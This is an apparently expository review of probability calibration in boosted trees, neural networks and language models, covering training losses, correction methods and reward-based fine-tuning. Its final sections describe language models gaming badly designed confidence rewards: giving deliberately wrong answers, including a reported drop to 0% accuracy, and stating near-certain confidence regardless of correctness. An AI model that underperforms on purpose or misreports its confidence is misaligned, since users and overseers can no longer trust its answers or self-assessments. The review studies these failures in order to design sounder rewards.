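In Manokhin and Grønhaug's 2026 benchmark, uncorrected CatBoost came second among 21 classifiers on log loss. They also applied five corrections to every model. The best two were Venn–Abers prediction (which builds on isotonic regression) and beta calibration (a more flexible relative of Platt scaling), which lowered log loss by about 14% on average across all models. Platt scaling lowered log loss by about 10% on average but helped in only half the cases.

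By contrast, correction often made CatBoost's log loss worse. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the correction from that of the smaller training set. Training an uncorrected CatBoost on the same reduced data would have separated the two.

Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, used the results for 30 of these binary problems to compare the three libraries. He measured calibration with Spiegelhalter's Z, which compares the observed squared error with the value one would expect if the predicted probabilities were correct. An absolute value above 1.96 is statistically significant at the 5% level. Each problem had five test sets, which makes 150 in all:

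| Library | Mean absolute Z | Test sets with significant miscalibration | Change in log loss after Venn–Abers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1.88 | 40% | +2.1% |
| LightGBM | 5.61 | 81% | −6.5% |
| XGBoost | 8.70 | 97% | −12.6% |

(For XGBoost, the paper also gives a figure of −10.8% for the last column.)

The same benchmark included two more implementations of gradient boosting, both from scikit-learn. Manokhin ranked all 21 classifiers by absolute Z on each test set, and the average ranks of the five gradient boosting implementations ranged from 7.4 for scikit-learn's standard version to 16.7 for XGBoost. All five minimise log loss by default and use the logistic function, so their differences must come from other parts of the algorithms and from their settings, such as tree size, penalties and the number of rounds.

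The absolute value of Z omits the sign, which would show whether predictions were too extreme or too moderate, because the squared error is larger than expected when predictions are, on the whole, too close to 0 and 1. The absolute value also grows with the number of test cases, so a small error can produce a large value in a large test set. The fall in XGBoost's log loss after correction is better evidence that its errors were large enough to matter.

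Other studies have found XGBoost well calibrated. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports an expected calibration error of 0.022 to 0.024 for its uncorrected predictions, and corrections either reduced the error only a little or slightly increased it. *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports that LightGBM's predictions were too high in some parts of the scale and too low in others, but Platt scaling lowered the squared error only from 0.082 to 0.080.

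The boosted trees in the 2005 comparison gave vote shares, while current libraries add up log-odds, but researchers still cite the comparison as evidence about modern boosted trees. For example, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites it to support the statement that gradient-boosted trees tend to be miscalibrated.

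Studies of current libraries usually report calibration rather than the spread of the predictions. The calibration slope is related to spread. It is 1 when the predicted log-odds are as spread out as the true ones and above 1 when the predictions are too close together. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports slopes of 1.04 to 1.08 for declined loan applicants, so the predictions were slightly too close together. However, these slopes were measured after Platt scaling, so they are weak evidence about the raw output.

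On easy problems, squared error can show more directly that boosted trees predict close to 0 and 1. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of chronic kidney disease, reports a squared error of 0.005 on the test set for uncorrected XGBoost. Its predictions were therefore within about 0.07 of the outcomes on average. Since every outcome is 0 or 1, most of the predictions must have been near the ends of the scale. They were also close to the observed frequencies, with an expected calibration error of 0.031.

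## Why neural networks predict values near 0 and 1

A neural network can output 0.99 because the inputs nearly determine the class, which makes 0.99 about right, or because training has enlarged its scores beyond what the evidence supports. Log loss encourages this growth on separable data, as it does in boosting. Both causes can operate in the same network, and a histogram of its predictions doesn't separate their effects.

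### When the inputs nearly determine the class

With more than two classes, researchers usually look at the confidence, which is the probability a network gives to the class it predicts. A calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy, so if it is highly accurate, its average confidence must also be high.

Guo and colleagues trained a 152-layer network to read house numbers in street photographs. It misclassified about 2% of the test images and had an expected calibration error of 0.44%. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the calibration error, so the network's average confidence must have been between 97.5% and 98.5%, nearly all of it justified by the network's accuracy.

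*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) cites another network from the same study. This network sorted small photographs into the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset, with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. Its expected calibration error was 15.0%, the same as the difference between the two, so almost all the error was overconfidence, which easy images can't explain.

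### The gradient of log loss

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes how fast the loss changes with each weight (the gradient), then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

For a binary problem with a sigmoid output, the gradient with respect to the score has a simple form. Let p be the predicted probability and y the label, 0 or 1. The slope of log loss with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

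gradient = p − y

or prediction minus label. For a positive case with p = 0.9 the gradient is −0.1, so a slightly higher score still lowers the loss. The logistic function never reaches 1 at a finite score, so the gradient never reaches 0.

The gradients of cases with identical inputs and opposite labels can cancel, but separable data contain no such cases. If a network classifies all its training cases correctly, doubling the weights in its last layer doubles every score and lowers the log loss.

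Take a model with a single weight w and the score wx, and give it two training cases, a positive one at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1. By symmetry, the model gives the correct class the same probability in both cases. If w starts at 0 and the step size is 1, each step adds 1 minus that probability to w:

| Steps | Weight w | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.906 |
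| 100 | 4.59 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.999999 |

Training for ten times as many steps adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to the weight. The information in the two cases stays the same, so the model's confidence grows only because training continues.

### The direction settles while the weights grow

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that linear models with many weights behave in the same way. If a linear model can separate the training data, and gradient descent minimises log loss in small enough steps, then after t steps the weights are

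w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder

For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, so the weights settle in the direction of ŵ, which is the direction a support vector machine would find. This direction fixes the boundary between the classes. The norm of the weights, or their overall length, keeps growing with the logarithm of the training time, which moves the predicted probabilities toward 0 and 1.

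The training loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, while the direction of the weights approaches its limit only at a rate of about 1/log t. The boundary can therefore keep improving long after the training loss is tiny. But on new data, the growing weights also enlarge the scores of misclassified cases. Soudry and colleagues show that if the limiting boundary misclassifies even one validation case (a held-out case used to monitor training), the validation loss eventually rises with log t.

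They saw the same pattern in a convolutional network, which scans images with small filters. They trained it without weight penalties on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An epoch is one pass through the training data:

| Epoch | Norm of the last layer | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
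| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 0.03 | 10.4% | 0.55 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the network made fewer mistakes, but its validation loss more than doubled. If the correctly classified images added almost nothing to the final loss, the misclassified ones had an average loss of about 13. A loss of 13 corresponds to a predicted probability of roughly 2 in a million for the true class.

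Soudry and colleagues conclude that the rising loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and they recommend using the validation error to decide when to stop training. This is good advice for someone who needs only the predicted class, but the rising loss matters to anyone who uses the probabilities, because it means they are getting worse.

The proof covers deep networks only in special cases, such as when training changes a single layer and the hidden units have stopped switching on and off. The direction also depends on the algorithm. In one example, Adam, a variant of gradient descent with adaptive step sizes, settled on a different boundary. But any algorithm that brings log loss arbitrarily close to 0 must make the scores grow without limit.

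### Early stopping and weight decay

Early stopping ends training before the scores grow too large, but it also gives up later improvements in the boundary. If Soudry and colleagues had stopped at epoch 50, which had the lowest validation loss in the table, their error would have been 12.4% instead of 8.9%.

Weight decay changes where training ends. It adds a penalty to the loss, commonly λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, and so pulls each weight towards 0 with a force proportional to its size. In the example with one weight, growth stops when

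1 − p = λw

The probability of the correct class settles at 0.84 with λ = 0.1, at 0.966 with λ = 0.01 and at 0.995 with λ = 0.001, and longer training does not change these values.

The penalty alone determines these values. The two training cases don't show whether 84% or 99.5% of similar new cases would have the same label, so λ has to be chosen using held-out data. The best value may also depend on whether the goal is accuracy or calibration. Guo and colleagues varied weight decay in a 110-layer network and found that calibration kept improving as the penalty rose well past the value that gave the best accuracy.

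### Squared error

Squared error on a sigmoid output has a different gradient. Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − y), and multiplying by the slope of the logistic function gives

gradient = 2(p − y) × p(1 − p)

In log loss the factor p(1 − p) cancels. Here it remains, and it shrinks to 0 at both ends of the scale. For a case that is in fact negative, the gradients are:

| Predicted probability | Log loss | Squared error |
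|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

Log loss strongly corrects a confident mistake, while squared error barely corrects it. If a network trained with squared error assigns a negative case a probability of 0.999 early on, the prediction may stay there for a long time.

The vanishing gradient also slows the growth of correct scores. In the one-weight example, squared error brings the probability of the correct class to 0.984 after 1,000 steps and 0.9995 after a million, because the score grows as half the logarithm of the training time. A network trained with squared error still predicts values close to 0 and 1 on separable data, but it needs more training to get there.

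Applying squared error to the raw score removes the incentive for growth, because the scores then have a finite target, the label of 1 or −1. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, used a version of this loss for several classes. They trained the same image networks with square loss and with log loss, five times each, and kept most settings at their defaults:

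| Data and network | Loss | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | log loss | 95.2% | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | square loss | 95.0% | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | log loss | 79.8% | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | square loss | 78.9% | 0.068 |

(ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, and the number gives the count of layers.)

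Square loss improved calibration on both datasets but slightly reduced accuracy. However, the conversion from scores to probabilities changed along with the loss. Under square loss, the conversion is a linear formula instead of softmax, and that formula can give values below 0 or above 1.

Square loss gives the scores a finite target, which is a likelier explanation of the measured difference than the theoretical reason Hu and colleagues also offer for preferring square loss. Their reason is that log loss leaves an error on nearly certain cases if a network's scores can't exceed some limit C, because a sigmoid output then can't exceed 1 / (1 + exp(−C)), which is 0.993 for C = 5. This error makes predictions too moderate, but the networks in their experiment were overconfident under log loss.

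Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared the accuracy of networks trained with square loss and log loss on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision. For square loss, they kept the settings that earlier researchers had chosen for log loss, changing only the learning rate and, for tasks with many classes, the scale of the loss. Square loss was at least as accurate as log loss on 22 tasks. This shows that square loss is a practical alternative, but they didn't measure calibration, so their results don't show that it gives better probabilities.

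### The overconfident image networks of 2017

The networks in the 2005 comparison were well calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with much deeper networks. On CIFAR-100, LeNet had an expected calibration error of 4.9%, and a 110-layer ResNet had 16.5%. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer and easier classes, the errors were 3.0% and 4.6%. Across their image and text datasets, most networks had errors between 4% and 10%.

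To look for causes, they changed one feature of a network at a time and measured the calibration error:

- Depth: with 64 filters per layer, deeper ResNets were more accurate on CIFAR-100 but worse calibrated.
- Width: with 14 layers, adding filters had the same two effects.
- Batch normalisation: this technique rescales the values that pass between layers. It made a six-layer network slightly more accurate and worse calibrated.
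- Weight decay: a weaker penalty led to a larger calibration error.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" gives an explanation that agrees with the gradient of log loss. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can lower the loss only by raising the network's confidence. The paper reports training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and cutting the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 250. Test error then fell from 29% to 27%, but log loss on the test images rose because the network had overfitted its probabilities.

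Guo and colleagues write that they cannot claim causality. But every network in their experiments, including LeNet, minimised log loss, so the loss function alone can't account for the difference between calibration errors of 4.9% and 16.5%.

### Overconfidence without separable data

Bai and colleagues asked whether overconfidence requires a model large enough to memorise its training data. They studied logistic regression under favourable conditions, where the labels came from a logistic model with the same attributes and cases far outnumbered attributes. Such data are usually not separable, so the best weights are finite.

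They proved that the model is still overconfident. The theorem assumes d normally distributed attributes and n training cases, and lets both grow while their ratio stays fixed at a small value. The observed frequency is then lower than the prediction for every prediction above 0.5, and higher for every prediction below 0.5. The gap is roughly proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of training cases roughly halves it.

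This happens because the fitted weights partly follow chance patterns in the sample, which makes the weight vector too long and turns it away from the true direction. Suppose the true vector has length 1, and the fitted one is 20% longer and points 26 degrees away. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, but by the formula of Bai and colleagues, the true log-odds of cases with that prediction average only 1.04. The true log-odds also vary around that average, and because the logistic curve flattens towards 1, this variation lowers the mean probability slightly further, to about 0.73.

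In simulations with 100 attributes and between 400 and 10,000 cases, logistic regression was overconfident at every sample size, and most overconfident at the smallest. Bai and colleagues then used 25,000 real images, each with 3,072 attributes, from five CIFAR-10 classes. Logistic regression was overconfident on the true labels and even more overconfident on artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model, although it was the correct type of model for those labels.

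Overconfidence isn't inevitable. If the number of attributes stays fixed while the data grow without limit, the remaining errors are about equally likely to be toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Bai and colleagues also designed a link function that makes predictions slightly underconfident, but in their simulation this happened only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. A penalty on the weights generally reduces overconfidence by shortening the weight vector, provided it doesn't turn the vector much further from the true direction.

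Estimating many weights from limited data is therefore enough to cause overconfidence, even without training too long on separable data. Large networks usually have both problems.

### Label smoothing and focal loss

Some training methods pull predictions inwards by changing the target or the loss. Label smoothing replaces the labels 0 and 1 with less extreme values. With two classes and a strength of 0.1, the targets become 0.05 and 0.95. The gradient for a positive case is then p − 0.95, which is 0 at a score of 2.94. Beyond that point a larger score raises the loss, so even on separable data the scores have a limit. (Bai and colleagues note that John Platt used a form of label smoothing in 1999, in the method now called Platt scaling.)

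Focal loss keeps the labels and multiplies the log loss of each case by

(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability given to the correct class and γ is a positive number, often 2. At p = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.01, so cases that the network already gets right with high confidence have little influence.

The one-weight example shows how these losses differ:

| Loss | Probability after 1,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps | Limit |
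|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| Squared error on the sigmoid output | 0.984 | 0.9995 | 1 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Log loss with label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Focal loss slows the growth on separable data and label smoothing ends it.

*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) points out that neither label smoothing nor focal loss is a proper loss. When the classes overlap, a network that minimised either one perfectly would be underconfident. If the true probability is 0.99, the prediction that minimises expected loss is 0.94 under label smoothing of 0.1 and 0.85 under focal loss with γ = 2. If the true probability is 0.9, it is 0.69 under the same focal loss. In practice, this bias toward 0.5 may cancel the overconfidence that comes from limited data and long training, or it may overcorrect.

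Horowitz and Gal tested both outcomes. They trained networks with each loss, chose the settings by validation log loss, and measured the log loss on test data. They then measured it again after temperature scaling, a correction that divides all scores by one number fitted on held-out data. The table gives the values before and after this correction:

| Data | Trained on log loss | Focal loss | Label smoothing |
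|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.197, 0.158 | 0.157, 0.157 | 0.184, 0.183 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 0.879, 0.807 | 0.768, 0.768 | 0.839, 0.837 |
| Jannis (tabular) | 0.713, 0.712 | 0.796, 0.758 | 0.717, 0.716 |
| Covertype (tabular) | 0.252, 0.248 | 0.365, 0.293 | 0.277, 0.259 |

(The image rows are for a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more filters per layer.)

On CIFAR-10, focal loss gave the same result as ordinary training followed by the correction, so its benefit came mostly from making the scores smaller. On CIFAR-100, focal loss kept an advantage after correction. On the two tabular datasets, ordinary training already gave scores of about the right size, and focal loss made the predictions much worse. Rescaling reversed only part of that decline.

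### Newer image networks

The link between accuracy and overconfidence weakened in later designs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) examined 180 image models from 16 families, mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the most accurate families were also among the best calibrated, notably vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. Both work without convolutions and instead relate patches of an image to each other.

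Within most families, larger models were still somewhat worse calibrated, as in the 2017 results, but they were also more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested whether more pretraining (an earlier round of training, usually on a larger dataset) explained the differences between families. When they increased the number of pretraining images for one ResNet from 1.3 million to 300 million, its calibration error after temperature scaling stayed at 0.018 to 0.019. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is important, but the families also differ in their training methods, and the study doesn't separate the two.

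*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) reported that many recent models, including vision transformers, tend to be underconfident, and that several common calibration methods make this worse. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found the same tendency in three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), which they compared with a ResNet and two older transformers. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094. If all of that error was underconfidence, its average confidence was about 77%. An older vision transformer had a lower accuracy, 81.8%, but also a lower calibration error, 0.038.

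Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one number, corrected most of the problem in ConvNeXt, reducing its error to 0.016. It had done the same for the overconfident networks of 2017, but ConvNeXt's scores had to be made larger instead of smaller.

Networks tend to become more confident relative to their accuracy when images differ from the training data. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected in the same way as the original, this shift raised the older networks' calibration error by 0.016 to 0.051. It lowered the three newer networks' error by 0.022 to 0.037 because it partly cancelled their underconfidence.

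The trade-off between accuracy and calibration seen on ImageNet did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the networks to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, using datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers.

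The study did not test what causes the underconfidence. It lists the architecture, the pretraining data, and heavier regularisation and data augmentation (random changes to the training images) among the possible causes. Augmentation could limit the growth of the scores by making the training images harder to fit perfectly. But the study can't separate the effects of these factors, because it used only one version of each network on ImageNet and the versions differ in all these respects at once.

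### Vision and tabular networks in 2026

Berta and colleagues (2026) compared corrections on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. They scored each method by its win rate, the share of competing methods it beat on squared error, and included the uncorrected output as a method. On vision tasks, the uncorrected output had a win rate below 20%. On tabular data, its win rate was about half for classical models and somewhat under half for newer networks, for which the best corrections had win rates over 70%.

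Image networks therefore still tend to need correction, while tabular models often need little. The benchmark doesn't show in which direction the predictions were wrong. Its vision part also mixes older and newer networks and reuses some of Hekler and colleagues' predictions, so it isn't fully independent evidence about recent designs.

Horowitz and Gal's results support the same conclusion. Temperature scaling reduced the log loss of ordinarily trained networks by 20% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on CIFAR-100, which are image datasets, but by less than 2% on the tabular datasets Jannis and Covertype.

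Many newer tabular networks, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are foundation models. They learn in advance from a large number of datasets, many of them artificial. For a new problem, the model takes the labelled training cases as part of its input and predicts the remaining cases without changing its weights. Repeated passes over the user's training data therefore can't enlarge its scores.

Tanna, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models*, tested six of these models on 153 datasets. The strongest, TabICLv2, had an average accuracy of 88.1% and a log loss of 0.274. They measured calibration on a smaller set of tasks, where TabICLv2 had an expected calibration error of 0.024.

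They also combined the six models by feeding their predicted probabilities into a logistic regression. The combination was about as accurate, at 88.0%, but its log loss rose to 0.288 and its calibration error to 0.027. Tanna and colleagues attribute this to the logistic regression, which made the probabilities more extreme than the original models' probabilities. The regression minimised log loss on the training cases, as the foundation models do in pretraining, but it had to learn its weights from each dataset separately.

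## Language models: next-token prediction and training by reward

Language models are neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They first learn to predict existing text by minimising log loss, which tends to produce calibrated probabilities. Developers then usually train them further, often with rewards for good answers. Training by reward often makes the models overconfident.

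### Three kinds of confidence

In pretraining, the network reads a very large collection of texts and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the log loss on the token that follows. Because log loss is proper, this moves the predicted probabilities towards how often each token follows in such texts. A network with only this training is called a base model.

A classifier has one probability per class, but a language model's confidence in an answer can mean several things. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, distinguish three:

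- Token probability: the probability the network computes for the tokens of the answer. If the possible answers are A, B, C and D, this is an ordinary class probability.
- Answer frequency: the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. If 35 of 50 samples name Paris, in whatever wording, the confidence in Paris is 0.70.
- Stated confidence: a number the model writes, such as "90% sure".

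The probability a model gives a token sequence, the probability it gives an answer, and the confidence it states can differ widely. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but different token sequences, so each has a lower probability than the answer. Stated confidence is less directly tied to the loss. Pretraining makes the model likely to write "90%" where a human writer would have, but the model's own answers may not be right 90% of the time in those cases.

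### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Under a proper loss, a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by adjusting its predicted probabilities. For a base model that puts too much probability on its top answers, this means lowering the probability of every wording of those answers. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already have made any such improvement that is easy to learn. Because the model has to make the change token by token, it needs to estimate its likely final answer before it writes the first token. That is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but less so for a mathematics problem that takes many lines to solve.

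They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They drew 50 samples per question and measured how often each answer appeared. Nearly all base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When base models reasoned step by step before answering, they became underconfident on the mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

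Image classifiers are much less consistent, and Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the log loss on new text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training while the classification error falls, even if the log loss is rising.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that a calibrated base model must make some false statements about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict the training text badly.

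### Overconfidence after further training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward responses that people prefer, usually with a second network that predicts those preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without the second network. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0.

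In an early example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the report's histograms.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version also trained with DPO. The first two, both trained on log loss, were better calibrated than the third. This suggests that changing the objective harms calibration more than further training alone does. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

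The errors can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an expected calibration error of 25.2% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with example responses and DPO, and 21.2% for GPT-4o. Using pretrained models to adjust their confidence, without labelled answers, reduced the errors to 5.4% and 7.0%. This is indirect evidence that the pretrained models were much better calibrated.

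Whether calibration gets worse can depend on the kind of confidence and on the measure. Ma and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been through post-training, for correct answers to mathematics problems. The averages over five test sets were:

| Confidence | Training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Error where overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
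| Token probability | after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Stated | before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| Stated | after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |

The last column covers only bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. It is probably an average over those bins alone, since some of its values are higher than the overall error. The overall error fell for both kinds of confidence, largely because the model got more answers right. Overconfidence grew for token probabilities but shrank for stated confidence. Ma and colleagues also plot an average confidence that rises from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. The errors in the table are too small to be consistent with such high confidence, so the plot must use a different measurement.

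### How a reward changes the probabilities

Training by reward often includes a penalty for leaving the starting model. The objective is then the average reward minus b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / base probability) over the new model's answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by setting the slope with respect to each answer's probability to zero. The result is

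log(new probability) = log(base probability) + reward / b + constant

so training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward / b), and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take two possible answers with base probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, rewards of 1 and 0, and b = 0.5. The first answer gets 0.7 × exp(2) = 5.17 and the second stays at 0.30. Dividing by their sum gives the first answer a probability of 0.945. A weaker penalty moves it further:

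| b | Probability of the first answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 |
| 0.2 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 0.99998 |

The formula doesn't include the answer's chance of being right. If the base model was calibrated and people simply like the first answer better, that answer is still right 70% of the time, but the trained model gives it in about 95% of samples.

The problem remains even when the reward is for correctness. Suppose the first answer is right on 70% of similar questions, the second is right on the other 30%, and the model can't tell the two groups apart. The average rewards are then 0.7 and 0.3, and with b = 0.5 the first answer's probability rises from 0.7 to 0.84. Without a penalty it goes to 1, because always giving the first answer is right on 70% of questions, while giving it 70% of the time is right on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Log loss is lowest when the first answer's probability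 is 0.7.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward pushes a model in general to concentrate its probability, and that the penalty only opposes this. Any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they state that, without a penalty, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single response. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason why collapse may still happen. If the network can't represent the ideal mixture, a weak penalty favours models that concentrate on ever fewer correct responses. Concentrating on one wording of an answer raises the token probability of that wording but doesn't change the answer frequency.

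A different reward can keep the probabilities calibrated. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes one that subtracts the probability p of the chosen answer from the usual 1 or 0. In the example, the average reward is 0.7 − p for the first answer and 0.3 − (1 − p), or p − 0.7, for the second. The two are equal only at p = 0.7, where training on average leaves the probability unchanged. On average, this reward changes the weights in the direction that lowers squared error.

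The training algorithm also affects confidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probabilities of random outcomes, with log-likelihood, the negative of log loss, as the reward. Those trained with the popular GRPO algorithm were highly overconfident, while those trained with PPO or RLOO were well calibrated. GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The paper attributes the overconfidence to that division.

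### A reward for honest stated confidence

Let c be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence the model states. If the reward is c, it doesn't depend on q, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model states 5% or 99%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that nothing in this objective pushes a confident error down. Training can still change the stated confidence, but only as a side effect.

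Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a squared-error term:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so if the answer is right with probability p, the best confidence to state is p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the probability that it is right.

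Both terms are necessary. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

| Behaviour | Correctness only | Squared error only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, states 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Best answer, states 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With squared error alone, the deliberately wrong answer gets the highest expected reward. Subtracting log loss instead of squared error from correctness doesn't reliably prevent this, because log loss has no upper limit. In this example, the best answer would then have an expected reward of −0.07, so a wrong answer with a stated confidence near 0 would again be better.

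### The experiments of Damani and colleagues

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO and no penalty for leaving the starting model. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs hidden among others. They removed neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that some questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

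| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Both reward terms | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

(The separate classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that learned to predict whether the first one's answers were right.)

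The base model's stated confidence was badly calibrated, although base models' answer frequencies are usually reasonably well calibrated. After training on correctness alone, the calibration error, the mean squared error and the share of wrong answers on HotpotQA were all 0.37, and the stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. These figures fit a model that states nearly 100% confidence in every answer. The calibration error on HotpotQA therefore fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because more answers were right. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the calibration error rose.

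Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar result on mathematics tests. The calibration error was 0.26 with the correctness reward alone and 0.10 with both reward terms, and accuracy was almost the same.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Without the analysis, the model trained on both reward terms had a calibration error of only 0.09 on HotpotQA and used less than half as many tokens. Asking the model trained only on correctness for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

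An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high. On such data, the model could also give several contradictory answers in different samples, with confidences that added up to more than 100%. The experiments cover one model of moderate size, so they don't show how well the method works on much larger ones.

### Later rewards for confidence

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether badly chosen rewards really lead to deliberately wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a similar version of HotpotQA and measured accuracy by difficulty:

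| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

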